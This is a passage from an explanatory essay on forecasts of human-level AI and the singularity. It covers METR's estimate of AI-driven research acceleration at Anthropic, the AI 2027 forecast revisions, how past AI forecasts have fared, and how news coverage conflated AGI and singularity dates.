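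Outsiders can examine the part of the estimate that comes from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Mowshowitz notes that data from the public models alone could fit a single jump, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos, with no other change in pace. Adding unreleased internal models gives a speed-up of about 1.9 times, and a single jump explains the combined data poorly. Earlier in the year, Todd considered the public evidence in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and judged it too early to tell whether progress was accelerating.

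METR also guessed that AI accounts for "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration in progress. The evidence that Anthropic redacted includes METR's reasons for this estimate and its analysis of possible bottlenecks. The estimate is therefore an informed judgment, unlike the index scores.

Other evidence also supports a large effect on individual researchers, but estimates of its size vary. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a July note, METR (2026) calculates what the figure would imply if the code were as good as before and coding had taken up half of researchers' time. In the simplest model, researchers would be √8, or about 2.8, times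 as productive. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the range is 2.3 to 2.7.

METR (2026) surveyed a wider group of technical workers. The workers thought AI had made their work twice as valuable by March 2026, up from 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, and they expected this to rise to 2.5 times by March 2027. METR lists reasons to doubt that the gains are this large.

According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's staff informally estimated by autumn that internal models made them about 12 times as productive. She reaches a similar figure from METR's estimate. Better algorithms and more computing power both contribute to AI progress, so doubling the overall pace through algorithms alone requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If research labor and computing power for experiments matter equally,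 labor has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the required speed-up would be higher, perhaps ten times.

The agreement between ten and twelve is weaker evidence than it looks. At the conversion rates in the table of researchers' speed-ups, a twelvefold increase would make overall progress 2.9 times faster on Redwood Research's estimate, 2.3 times on the AI Futures Project's and 1.6 times on Anthropic's. All three results lie within METR's range, so these measurements are too imprecise to settle the dispute about computing power. The staff's figure is also their own impression of their productivity.

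METR's result surprised well-informed people. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic told investors in November that it might soon meet its threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold requires progress at twice the fastest earlier rate, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by July, though it agrees that those models posed little risk of catastrophe.

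### AI 2027 and its revisions

The AI Futures Project, which became known for its detailed scenario *AI 2027* (April 2025), has turned this kind of evidence into dates. In the scenario, a fictional American company has AI that outperforms its best programmers by March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher that summer, and superintelligence around the end of the year. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the group wrote it because people often listed things AI might do without working out how events would unfold.

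Readers of AI 2027 often assumed that its writers gave superintelligence an even chance of arriving by 2027. The writers have said that their median forecasts were later, and that the scenario was close to what most of them thought was the single most likely timing, around 2027 or 2028. The median is later than the most likely year because AI could arrive decades after that year but only a few years before it.

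In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its original calculations with the AI Futures Model, which has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding. This stage ends with the Automated Coder, which the group defines as AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The first version of the model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective computing power it would take to reach that point. In the second stage, AI gains research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. The third stage is the intelligence explosion, if the feedback is strong enough.

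The new model put the full automation of coding at least three years later than the calculations behind *AI 2027*, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. A summer 2026 update moved the dates slightly earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, then gave a 50 percent chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029. AI reaches this level when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

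Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts within days of METR's report. They inferred from its figures that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4 percent. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much.

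| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's own estimates of their productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
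| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model that match a 1.7-fold effect in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The model's date moves later when its runs must also match an effect of only 1.2 times in May 2026, because that figure indicates slower growth than in a typical run that matches only the November figure. Another simple model, by Tom Davidson, gives superintelligence in about a year if a software explosion occurs, but whether one would occur is in dispute.

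The dates agree well, but the methods are not independent. They rely on METR's assessment, Anthropic's internal data or both, so an error in those sources would affect several of the dates together. If the overall speed-up were 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, and AI were responsible for 80 percent of it, AI alone would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2 times. That would be far less surprising under the AI Futures Model, and the case for moving the dates would be much weaker.

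Few of the steps from the evidence to a forecast date are measurements. The index scores of Anthropic's models and the share of tasks at each level of automation are measured, although the company decides how to classify the tasks. How much of the speed-up is due to AI is a judgment. The forecasters then have to assume how much AI's research taste must improve to match that of the best people. They also have to assume that it will keep improving at the recent rate and that computing power will not become a tighter limit as AI does more of the work.

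Lifland and colleagues acknowledge several of these weaknesses, including that staff may overestimate their own productivity. They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and they warn that the modeling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusions. They also tried to explain why their model had been so wrong in August but could not reach a firm answer. This is a good reason to be cautious about the row that relies on the model, because that row uses the small fraction of runs that happened to match the new evidence.

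The update's title refers to an intelligence explosion in 2027, a stronger claim than its central forecast. A superhuman AI researcher would complete the automation of AI research, but progress would keep accelerating only if *r* were well above 1. The group's members give chances of between 35 and 65 percent that a more advanced milestone, AI that surpasses the top human experts at virtually every task, will be reached before 2028. These forecasts are much earlier than those of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose experts gave a 25 percent chance of agreement by 2039 that a less demanding form of AGI has been achieved, if it comes this century. The panel answered in the spring of 2026, before METR's report.

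An intelligence explosion inside AI companies would not immediately produce a singularity in Kurzweil's sense either. Chan and colleagues note that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology as a whole very much, since laboratory experiments take time and new materials need supply chains. To forecast the effects outside the companies in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR and the Forecasting Research Institute first had to define a threefold acceleration of AI progress. They then asked about broad signs of upheaval, including an unprecedented rise or fall in the world's energy consumption. An unprecedented rise would require new power stations, which would take time to build even if AI designed them quickly.

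## How past forecasts have fared

Most of the dates described so far are still in the future, so nobody can check them yet. But people have published dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of the early ones have passed. Forecasters have also made short-range predictions about test scores and company revenue, which are easier to check. The old forecasts that have come due were too early, and most of the recent ones have been too late.

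### Predictions from 1950 to 2012

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In the same year, I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century. Neither prediction came true by its deadline.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied the wider record in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), using a collection of 257 predictions about AI. They reduced each of the 95 dated predictions to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, or the year to which the predictor gave a 50 percent chance. A few people had given a date only for machines well below or well above human level. Armstrong and Sotala used those dates unchanged, so the collection mixes milestones somewhat.

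More than a third of the predictions put the arrival of AI about 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts and non-experts gave similar answers, and recent predictions resembled older ones that had already failed. If people in 1970 and people in 2010 both expect AI in twenty years, the forty years of research in between have had little influence on the forecast. Forecasters may choose twenty years because it is soon enough to interest an audience but far enough away that few people will check the prediction.

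The collection probably leans toward early dates, because someone who expects AI in three hundred years has little reason to announce it. Surveys reduce this problem by asking everyone on a list. In the survey by Müller and Bostrom, the median date was 2040 among people at a conference on AGI and 2048 to 2050 in the three other expert groups, one of which was made up of the most-cited AI researchers. People who had chosen to work on AGI expected it somewhat sooner, but this difference is small compared with the disagreement among individuals, whose dates had a standard deviation of 153 years.

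### Within a forecaster's lifetime?

Many people suspect that forecasters predict AI will arrive just early enough for them to live to see it. Kevin Kelly, the critic of Kurzweil's exponential curves, called this the Maes-Garreau law, partly after the computer scientist Pattie Maes. She noticed that colleagues who hoped to upload their minds to computers expected this to become possible around the time they turned seventy.

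The Maes-Garreau law holds that people tend to predict that a technology will arrive shortly before their own expected death. Armstrong and Sotala tested this by comparing each predicted date with the predictor's life expectancy, and found no cluster of dates just before the predictors' expected deaths.

Many predictions fall within the predictor's lifetime, but this is weak evidence of wishful thinking. A 45-year-old can expect to live about another 35 years, so a twenty-year prediction easily falls within that time. It would be a better sign of bias if older predictors consistently gave shorter waits than younger ones. Individual cases don't settle the matter. Good was 48 when he chose the end of the century as his date, by which time he would be 84. Kurzweil will be 97 in 2045, if he is still alive.

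### Recent forecasts were mostly too slow

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which supplied the superforecasters' figures for Cotra's model, also included questions that have since been settled. According to Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts debated in teams for four months, with rewards for accurate forecasts and good explanations. They made the last changes to their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

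The institute later scored the forecasts that superforecasters and AI experts had made of AI's results on four tests, two of mathematics, one of general knowledge and one of reading comprehension. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7 percent chance to the results that AI achieved, and AI experts 24.6 percent. For a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3 and 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

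In another survey, an AI model passed one of the forecasts while the survey was still open. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports the predictions of 421 people who answered between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. One question concerned FrontierMath, a set of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. The best score was 2 percent when the survey opened. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24 percent, already above earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. OpenAI had paid for the test and could see most of the problems, so this first result called for some caution, but later models scored much higher.

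Todd compared forecasts made since early 2025 with what happened by October 2026. Several come from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he joined in August 2025. His forecasts for the two tests in the table were higher than most panelists', so the typical errors were larger than those shown. LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
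| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80 percent time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | About 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
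| Share of work tasks done with AI at the end of 2025 | 4% (most panelists) | 5.7% |

The forecast in the third row required little foresight. The Forecasting Research Institute collected this forecast in April and May 2026, when METR's longest published horizon at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours. METR added a result for Anthropic's Mythos model on May 8, three days before the survey closed. According to Todd, AI had by then reached the three hours that most people expected for December.

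Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether this would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated test scores as if they rose by equal steps. A model that goes from 2 to 4 percent has doubled the number of problems it can solve, and a similar advance from 10 percent would take it to about 20 percent rather than 12.

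Correcting the second mistake would still have left the forecast for FrontierMath too low. A model that scores 24 percent solves about one problem for every three it fails, and one that scores 40 percent solves two for every three, so the ratio of successes to failures roughly doubled during 2025. Another doubling in 2026 would have raised the score to about 58 percent by the end of the year, but AI had reached 94 percent by September.

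### The Riemann hypothesis

The largest error was about when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics. When AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in December 2024, their median answer was about 2054. The question gave as an example the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Respondents to the 2023 survey had given a similar estimate of 27 years. According to VentureBeat, they expected AI to take 22 years even to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal.

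AI solved the first of these problems after 21 months. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that the company wrote out its results in Lean, a language that expresses mathematical arguments precisely enough for a computer to check every step.

The Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, concerns how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. That is probably more than people have ever written in the language, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s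 most famous problem*.

A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the checks. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same result, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly the statement in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

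It is debatable whether this counts as AI solving the problem, because Alpöge contributed a great deal. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account, in which he had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the right version of the full problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." A strict reader could say that the survey did not ask about an expert working with a machine.

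That objection is weaker for AI's other results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between Alpöge's months of work with Claude and the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Few of those problems were as famous as Alpöge's, but settling hundreds of open questions with so little help is far ahead of what researchers expected for the 2020s.

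A median date of 2054 allows for some chance of an early success, so one surprise does not prove that a forecaster was careless. But almost everyone thought a solution this early was very unlikely. Todd, who was more optimistic than most panelists about AI in mathematics, had put the chance of such a solution by December 2027 at 7 percent. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few who foresaw it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

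Forecasts of when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved were still far off shortly before the proof. Metaculus users expected it in about 2035, and in July they had expected it in the 2040s. Mowshowitz notes that many users rarely update their answers, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though still well after 2026. Within five days of the announcement, traders on a prediction market gave more than even odds that someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028. They had given it 5 percent the week before. Mowshowitz thinks 5 percent was too low but calls the jump an overreaction.

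### Forecasts that were too fast

Respondents to the *AI 2025* survey underestimated progress in mathematics and overestimated it in software engineering. They expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real programs, to reach 88 percent by the end of 2025. It reached 81 percent, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). They also underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

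*AI 2027* made a larger error on the same test. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5 percent, so the actual gain was about a fifth of the predicted one. Its revenue forecast of $18 billion a year was slightly low, as OpenAI reached about $20 billion.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress on measurable quantities was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. In July they raised this to about 75 percent. The scenario's final stage, from the full automation of coding to superintelligence, fills the year 2027. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, this stage would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75 percent, from about July 2027 to November 2028. These dates assume a constant pace, but in February the two forecasters expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more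 slowly.

The score also depends on how the predictions are combined. The 65 percent figure is an average over categories of prediction. In February, averaging over individual predictions would have given 75 percent, and taking the median would have given 84 percent. For time horizons, the original graph contained an error. Progress was 66 percent as fast as that graph showed, but 104 percent as fast as the underlying model implied.

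Lifland and Kokotajlo also judged in February that AI was speeding up research less than the scenario had predicted. By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that this speedup was five months ahead of the scenario. Most of the change came from METR's report on Anthropic, so any judgment of how well *AI 2027* has predicted the feedback loop depends heavily on one assessment whose evidence is largely secret.

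Todd found that company leaders were the only group whose forecasts were mostly too optimistic, and he thinks they were only slightly so. His rule of thumb is that whatever they expect in six months will take six to eighteen months. A forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fits this fairly well. In March 2025 he said that AI could be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Fourteen months later, Anthropic said that AI wrote over 80 percent of the company's own approved code, and the share elsewhere was presumably lower.

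Their broader forecasts have done worse. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single person by around the end of 2025. Few people would say this came true, but Musk named no test that could settle it. Todd's rule therefore works best for specific products and abilities over a year or two, and there is little evidence that it works for dates of AGI.

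### What these results can calibrate

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 30 percent chance happen about 30 percent of the time. Checking this requires many forecasts whose outcomes are known. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of such forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting, and add that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years.

The failed forecasts of test scores are also not fully independent of one another. FrontierMath, the Olympiad, LiveCodeBench Pro and the Riemann hypothesis all involve answers that a computer or a marking scheme can check, and companies found that they could train models very effectively on such problems. A forecaster who didn't foresee this would be wrong on all four. Kurzweil's successful predictions are not fully independent of one another either.

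So far, forecasts of human-level AI have been tested only when the predicted date passed and it had not arrived. When a forecast gives probabilities, such a test reveals very little about its accuracy. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median estimates for machines able to do most human professions were a 10 percent chance by 2022, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075. No such machine existed in 2022, as one would expect if the chance was 10 percent. A person who held these views and learned nothing else should then have lowered their estimate of the chance by 2040 from 50 to 44 percent (0.4 ÷ 0.9), and moved their median date from 2040 to about 2044.

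Some long-range forecasts are also too inconsistent to calibrate. After the 2022 tournament, about 26 percent of superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance of arising by 2070, but about 38 percent agreed with a statement that it would arise within fifty years (by the end of 2072). The two extra years cannot explain the gap, so it is probably due to the different wording.

Forecasts of an AI-driven singularity have even less of a track record. Good's deadline has passed, but Vinge's range runs until 2030 and Kurzweil's date is 2045. Von Foerster's date has also passed, but he based it on population growth, not AI. Forecasts of how long a singularity would take to follow human-level AI cannot be tested yet, because human-level AI has not arrived. The closest thing to a test is the AI Futures Model's estimate of how much AI would be speeding up research by November 2026, which was too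 low if METR is right. That test covers an early stage of the feedback loop, so it cannot show whether the loop will keep accelerating.

### Is human-level AI also closer than forecasters think?

One view is that the habits that made people underestimate AI's test scores probably also affect their other forecasts. Todd had expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas, but in mathematics the gap turned out to be small. Mathematics had been one of the best examples for researchers who rely on such a gap to put human-level AI decades away, and they can no longer use it. The revenue figures also support this view, because customers who spend $100 billion a year are paying for more than high test scores.

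Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, adds that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is better evidence than earlier results because people had for decades named it as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. A famous problem that nobody named in advance may just happen to suit machines. He expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything that can be tested, including improving AI itself.

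The other answer is that people have misjudged which abilities are hard, and that this is weak evidence about when machines will have all of them. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took almost forty, and the machine that beat the champion could only play chess. Today's models are far more general, but high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) must also be able to do nursing and plumbing, and a proof in number theory is little evidence about either ability. Most forecasters were also right to expect no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

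The 2023 survey allows a rough test of whether the error in the mathematics forecast also applies to the HLMI forecast. Respondents expected AI to solve a famous mathematical problem in 27 years, and it took about three. They expected HLMI in 24 years. If they had been wrong by the same factor of about nine, HLMI would have arrived in the middle of 2026, and it did not. The mathematics error is a good reason to expect AI sooner in work where a computer can check the result, including part of AI research. It justifies a smaller change to forecasts for work that is harder to check, but the settled forecasts do not show how much smaller.

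## How public discussion merges the two dates

Most people meet these forecasts in news stories or on websites that collect predictions. By then, a date may have lost the definition of the event being forecast, or a condition such as "if this happens at all". It may also have been attached to a different event, so that a forecast of human-level AI is reported as a forecast of the singularity. Most of the original forecasts are public, so readers can trace where these changes happened.

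### One chart with two labels

AIMultiple, a research firm that evaluates new technologies, has kept a running collection of AI forecasts since 2017. In its November 9, 2026 version, Dilmegani's *AGI/Singularity* counts about 10,000 predictions from 11 surveys with more than 6,000 participants, three forecasting platforms and 18 individuals. Almost all of these people were predicting when some form of human-level AI would arrive. Yet the text under the main chart says it shows "the anticipated year of the singularity". A methods section near the end of the article says the same chart shows "the expected year of AGI development", which is much more accurate.

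The label is deliberate, because Dilmegani states that AGI and superintelligence are newer names for the same event as the singularity. But the article also defines superintelligence as a stage beyond AGI. It summarizes Müller and Bostrom's survey, whose respondents gave superintelligence a 10 percent chance of following within two years of human-level machines and a 75 percent chance within thirty, so they treated the two as separate events. In January 2024 a confused reader asked in the comments whether AIMultiple was calling the arrival of AGI the singularity, and nobody replied.

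Singularity dates are also mistaken for AGI dates. A list of predictions by well-known entrepreneurs and researchers gives Kurzweil's date as 2045, next to other people's dates for AGI, but 2045 is his date for the singularity. His date for human-level AI is 2029. The chart averages individual predictions made in the same year, so this mistake would put the point sixteen years too late if Kurzweil's were the only prediction, or two years too late if it were averaged with seven others of equal weight.

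Another entry in the list began as a joke by Patrick Winston, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory. He observed that for the past 50 years people had been predicting human-level intelligence in 20 years. "Forced into a corner, with a knife at my throat," he wrote, he would say 20 years too. A reader pointed out in 2021 that Winston was probably not serious. Dilmegani reworded the entry and agreed that AIMultiple should have read the source more carefully, but the list still gives Winston's date as 2040.

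### Averaging answers to different questions

Even if it were labeled correctly, the chart would be hard to interpret because it pools forecasts that use different definitions. These are four of the platform forecasts that Dilmegani reports for August 2026.

| Question | Forecast | Participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First "weakly general" AI (Metaculus) | 2028 | 1,800 |
| AI passes a long, adversarial Turing test (Metaculus) | 2029 | 180 |
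| First general AI system (Metaculus) | 2033 | 1,900 |
| AI passes a "high-quality" adversarial Turing test (Manifold) | 2034 | 1,100 |

AIMultiple uses weighted averages but doesn't explain the weights. If it weights forecasts by number of participants, these four average out at 2031, which is not a forecast of any of the four events. If a thousand more people answered the question about weakly general AI and all said 2028, the chart would show AGI getting closer even though no one had changed their mind.

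Something like this may explain why the chart shows scientists in 2012 expecting AGI in 2045 and scientists in 2018 expecting it in 2068. The two dates come from different surveys. Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. The 2018 survey, by Ross Gruetzemacher, asked 165 experts about machines that could do 99 percent of the tasks people are paid for. The second standard is much harder to meet, and different people answered. When a reader asked why the date had moved so far, Sıla Ermut, who wrote the article with Dilmegani, suggested that researchers had come to appreciate how difficult general intelligence is. Researchers may have become more pessimistic between 2012 and 2018, but these two dates are poor evidence that they did.

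An average of years also leaves out people who answered "never". In a 2019 survey that Dilmegani cites, 45 percent of respondents chose a date before 2060, 34 percent chose a later one and 21 percent said the event would never happen. The median for all respondents falls after 2060, since only 45 percent chose an earlier date. Among those who gave a date, 57 percent (45 ÷ 79) chose one before 2060, so their median falls before 2060. Leaving out the people who said "never" therefore gives a forecast of when the event will happen, assuming that it does.

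The article's account of the large surveys is similarly incomplete. It gives 2047 as the 2023 survey's date for high-level machine intelligence but omits the same survey's date for full automation of labor, 2116. It gives the Forecasting Research Institute panel's date of 2050 and notes that this is conditional on AGI occurring, but omits the experts' estimate of an 80 percent chance that AGI will occur this century. Readers need that figure to work out the unconditional date.

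### From 2040 to six months

In May 2025, the collection contained 8,590 predictions. In *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?*, Dilmegani summarized recent surveys by saying that AI researchers predicted AGI around 2040. By September, a magazine article about the collection was circulating with the headline *Humanity May Achieve the Singularity Within the Next 6 Months, Scientists Suggest* (2025).

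The six-month figure came from one person, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, whom the article places at the extreme end of the range. The article also reports that most respondents thought AGI would probably arrive within the next half-century. The headline writer took the earliest of thousands of predictions, attributed it to "scientists" and changed the event being predicted. Amodei himself had written more cautiously in October 2024 that what he calls powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might also take much longer.

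The article then stayed in circulation with a shorter countdown. By January 13, 2026, the Popular Mechanics headline was *Humanity May Achieve the Singularity Within the Next 3 Months, Scientists Suggest* (2026). Six months from September and three months from January both end in the spring of 2026, so someone had updated the countdown without a new forecast. That spring passed without a singularity. Other sites copied the text. The summary on mediastreet.ie opens by mentioning predictions of the singularity and of AGI together, as if the terms were interchangeable.

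Two months before the six-month headline, the same magazine published *A Scientist Says Humans Will Reach the Singularity Within 20 Years* (Orf, 2025). The word "singularity" was correct there, because the article reported Kurzweil's forecast for the singularity itself. The six-month headline came from Amodei's earliest date for something closer to AGI. A regular reader would have seen the singularity move from twenty years away to six months away over one summer, though no forecaster had changed his mind.

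### A singularity in translation

Journalists found the word "singularity" already attached to the AIMultiple forecasts, and to an earlier forecast from the translation industry. Translated, a company based in Rome, records how long professional editors take to correct its machine translations. They needed about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 and about 2 seconds by 2022. Correcting a human translator's work takes about 1 second per word. The company projected that its machine translations would need no more correction than that by around the end of the decade, and presented the trend as a measure of how fast AI was approaching the singularity. In January 2023 a headline announced that humanity might reach the singularity within seven years.

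The measurement is good because it covers about two billion edits made during ordinary paid work, which is more realistic than most benchmarks. The date is less certain than the headline makes it sound, because it depends on the shape of the curve. Editing time reaches 1 second in about 2027 if it keeps falling by the same number of seconds each year, but in about 2031 if it falls by the same percentage each year.

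In either case, the event is that editors spend no longer on a machine's translation than on a person's. Translated called this a singularity because it considered language so central to human thought that a machine able to translate as well as people would be close to general intelligence. That was a reasonable guess in 2022, but it would at most connect translation to human-level AI. Editing times are not evidence that such a machine would speed up technological change, since a system could match human translators without ever having designed an experiment.

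### The singularity as a description of the present

Some technology executives use the word "singularity" for something that has already started. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, opened his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* by claiming that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Elon Musk posted in January 2026 that "we have entered the Singularity", replying to a software founder who was amazed by how much programming he had done over the holidays.

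Neither statement specifies what would prove it wrong. Altman's essay describes a gradual process in which people quickly get used to each new wonder. This partly resembles Kurzweil's idea of ever faster change, but it is almost the opposite of Vinge's idea that people can't foresee what comes next.

Anyone who treats the singularity and AGI as one event will also get contradictory dates from Altman. According to Dilmegani, he said in 2026 that by the end of that year OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI, meaning one that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. By his own account, the takeoff had begun at least a year before AGI. These dates are consistent if "takeoff" means the early part of a long acceleration.

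### How 2027 became 2034

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) led to a more complicated mix-up, in which reporters confused several statistics as well as several events. The scenario has two endings, one in which the race to build more powerful AI continues and a more hopeful one in which it slows down. In November 2025, to prevent misunderstandings, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, not their median.

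The note did not help much. In January 2026 an article in the business magazine Inc., *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027 and was now retracting it. In the scenario itself, superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027, and humanity's fate depends on the ending. The article presented one possible future as a firm prediction and got the month wrong. It also reported that Kokotajlo now expected superintelligence in 2034.

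Several newspapers ran similar stories. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their errors. Some implied that the group had been confident about 2027. Several compared the old most likely year with the date that the group's new model gives when every input is set to its median, which is a different kind of figure. Several also attributed the forecast on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although the site was using the settings of his colleague Eli Lifland, who expected slower progress. The 2034 date seems to have come from the site.

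A model's output with median inputs may be far from its median output. Suppose a project has two stages, and each is equally likely to take one, two or twelve years. The median for each stage is two years, so median inputs give a total of four years. But at least one stage takes twelve years in five of the nine possible combinations, so the median total is thirteen years. The gap in the AI Futures Model need not be as large or go in the same direction, but the example shows why the two figures should not be compared as if they were the same statistic.

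The group's records show how much its members had really changed their minds. The group defines AGI as AI that surpasses the top human experts at virtually every task.

| | April 2025 | January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dates in the news coverage | 2027 | 2034 |
| Kokotajlo's median date for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 |
| Lifland's median date for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo had moved his date by less than three years, but the coverage reported a shift of seven. The AI Futures Project accepts a little of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. In the discussion under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, its members say that they wrote to each publication and that the only one to reply denied that anything was wrong.

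The event attached to 2034 also changed. In January, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* correctly gave 2034 as the date for superintelligence and put autonomous AI research in the early 2030s. By October, 2034 was being reported as a date for AGI. Voss (2026) states in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034, and a few lines later that he expects superintelligence around 2034. The article also quotes him as saying that progress was "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. Those words appear to come from a November 2025 post in which Kokotajlo gave his current estimate as "around 2030".

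Voss supports the later date with a survey in which 76 percent of 475 AI researchers doubted that scaling up current methods would lead to AGI. But the survey did not include a question about when AGI would arrive. A researcher who doubts current methods may still expect someone to find better ones soon.

The story was also nine months out of date. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had already moved the group's forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he judged that the length of the coding tasks AI can complete was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. After seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do, he also lowered the level of capability he thought was needed, from completing tasks that take a person three years, with an 80 percent success rate, to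 completing tasks that take one year. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* moved the dates slightly earlier again in August. Readers in October therefore learned that a prominent forecaster had just become more cautious, when he had become less cautious over most of the year. Four weeks later, his group forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

Some coverage of that November forecast was much better. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), has a headline that translates roughly as "Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune: a super AI researcher may arrive next year", which names the right event. The text keeps the condition that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. It also explains that METR was guessing when it attributed about 80 percent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI, and it gives the 95 percent confidence interval for that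 acceleration, 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier pace, around METR's central figure of 1.9.

### The errors side by side

| What the forecast said | What the coverage said | Errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
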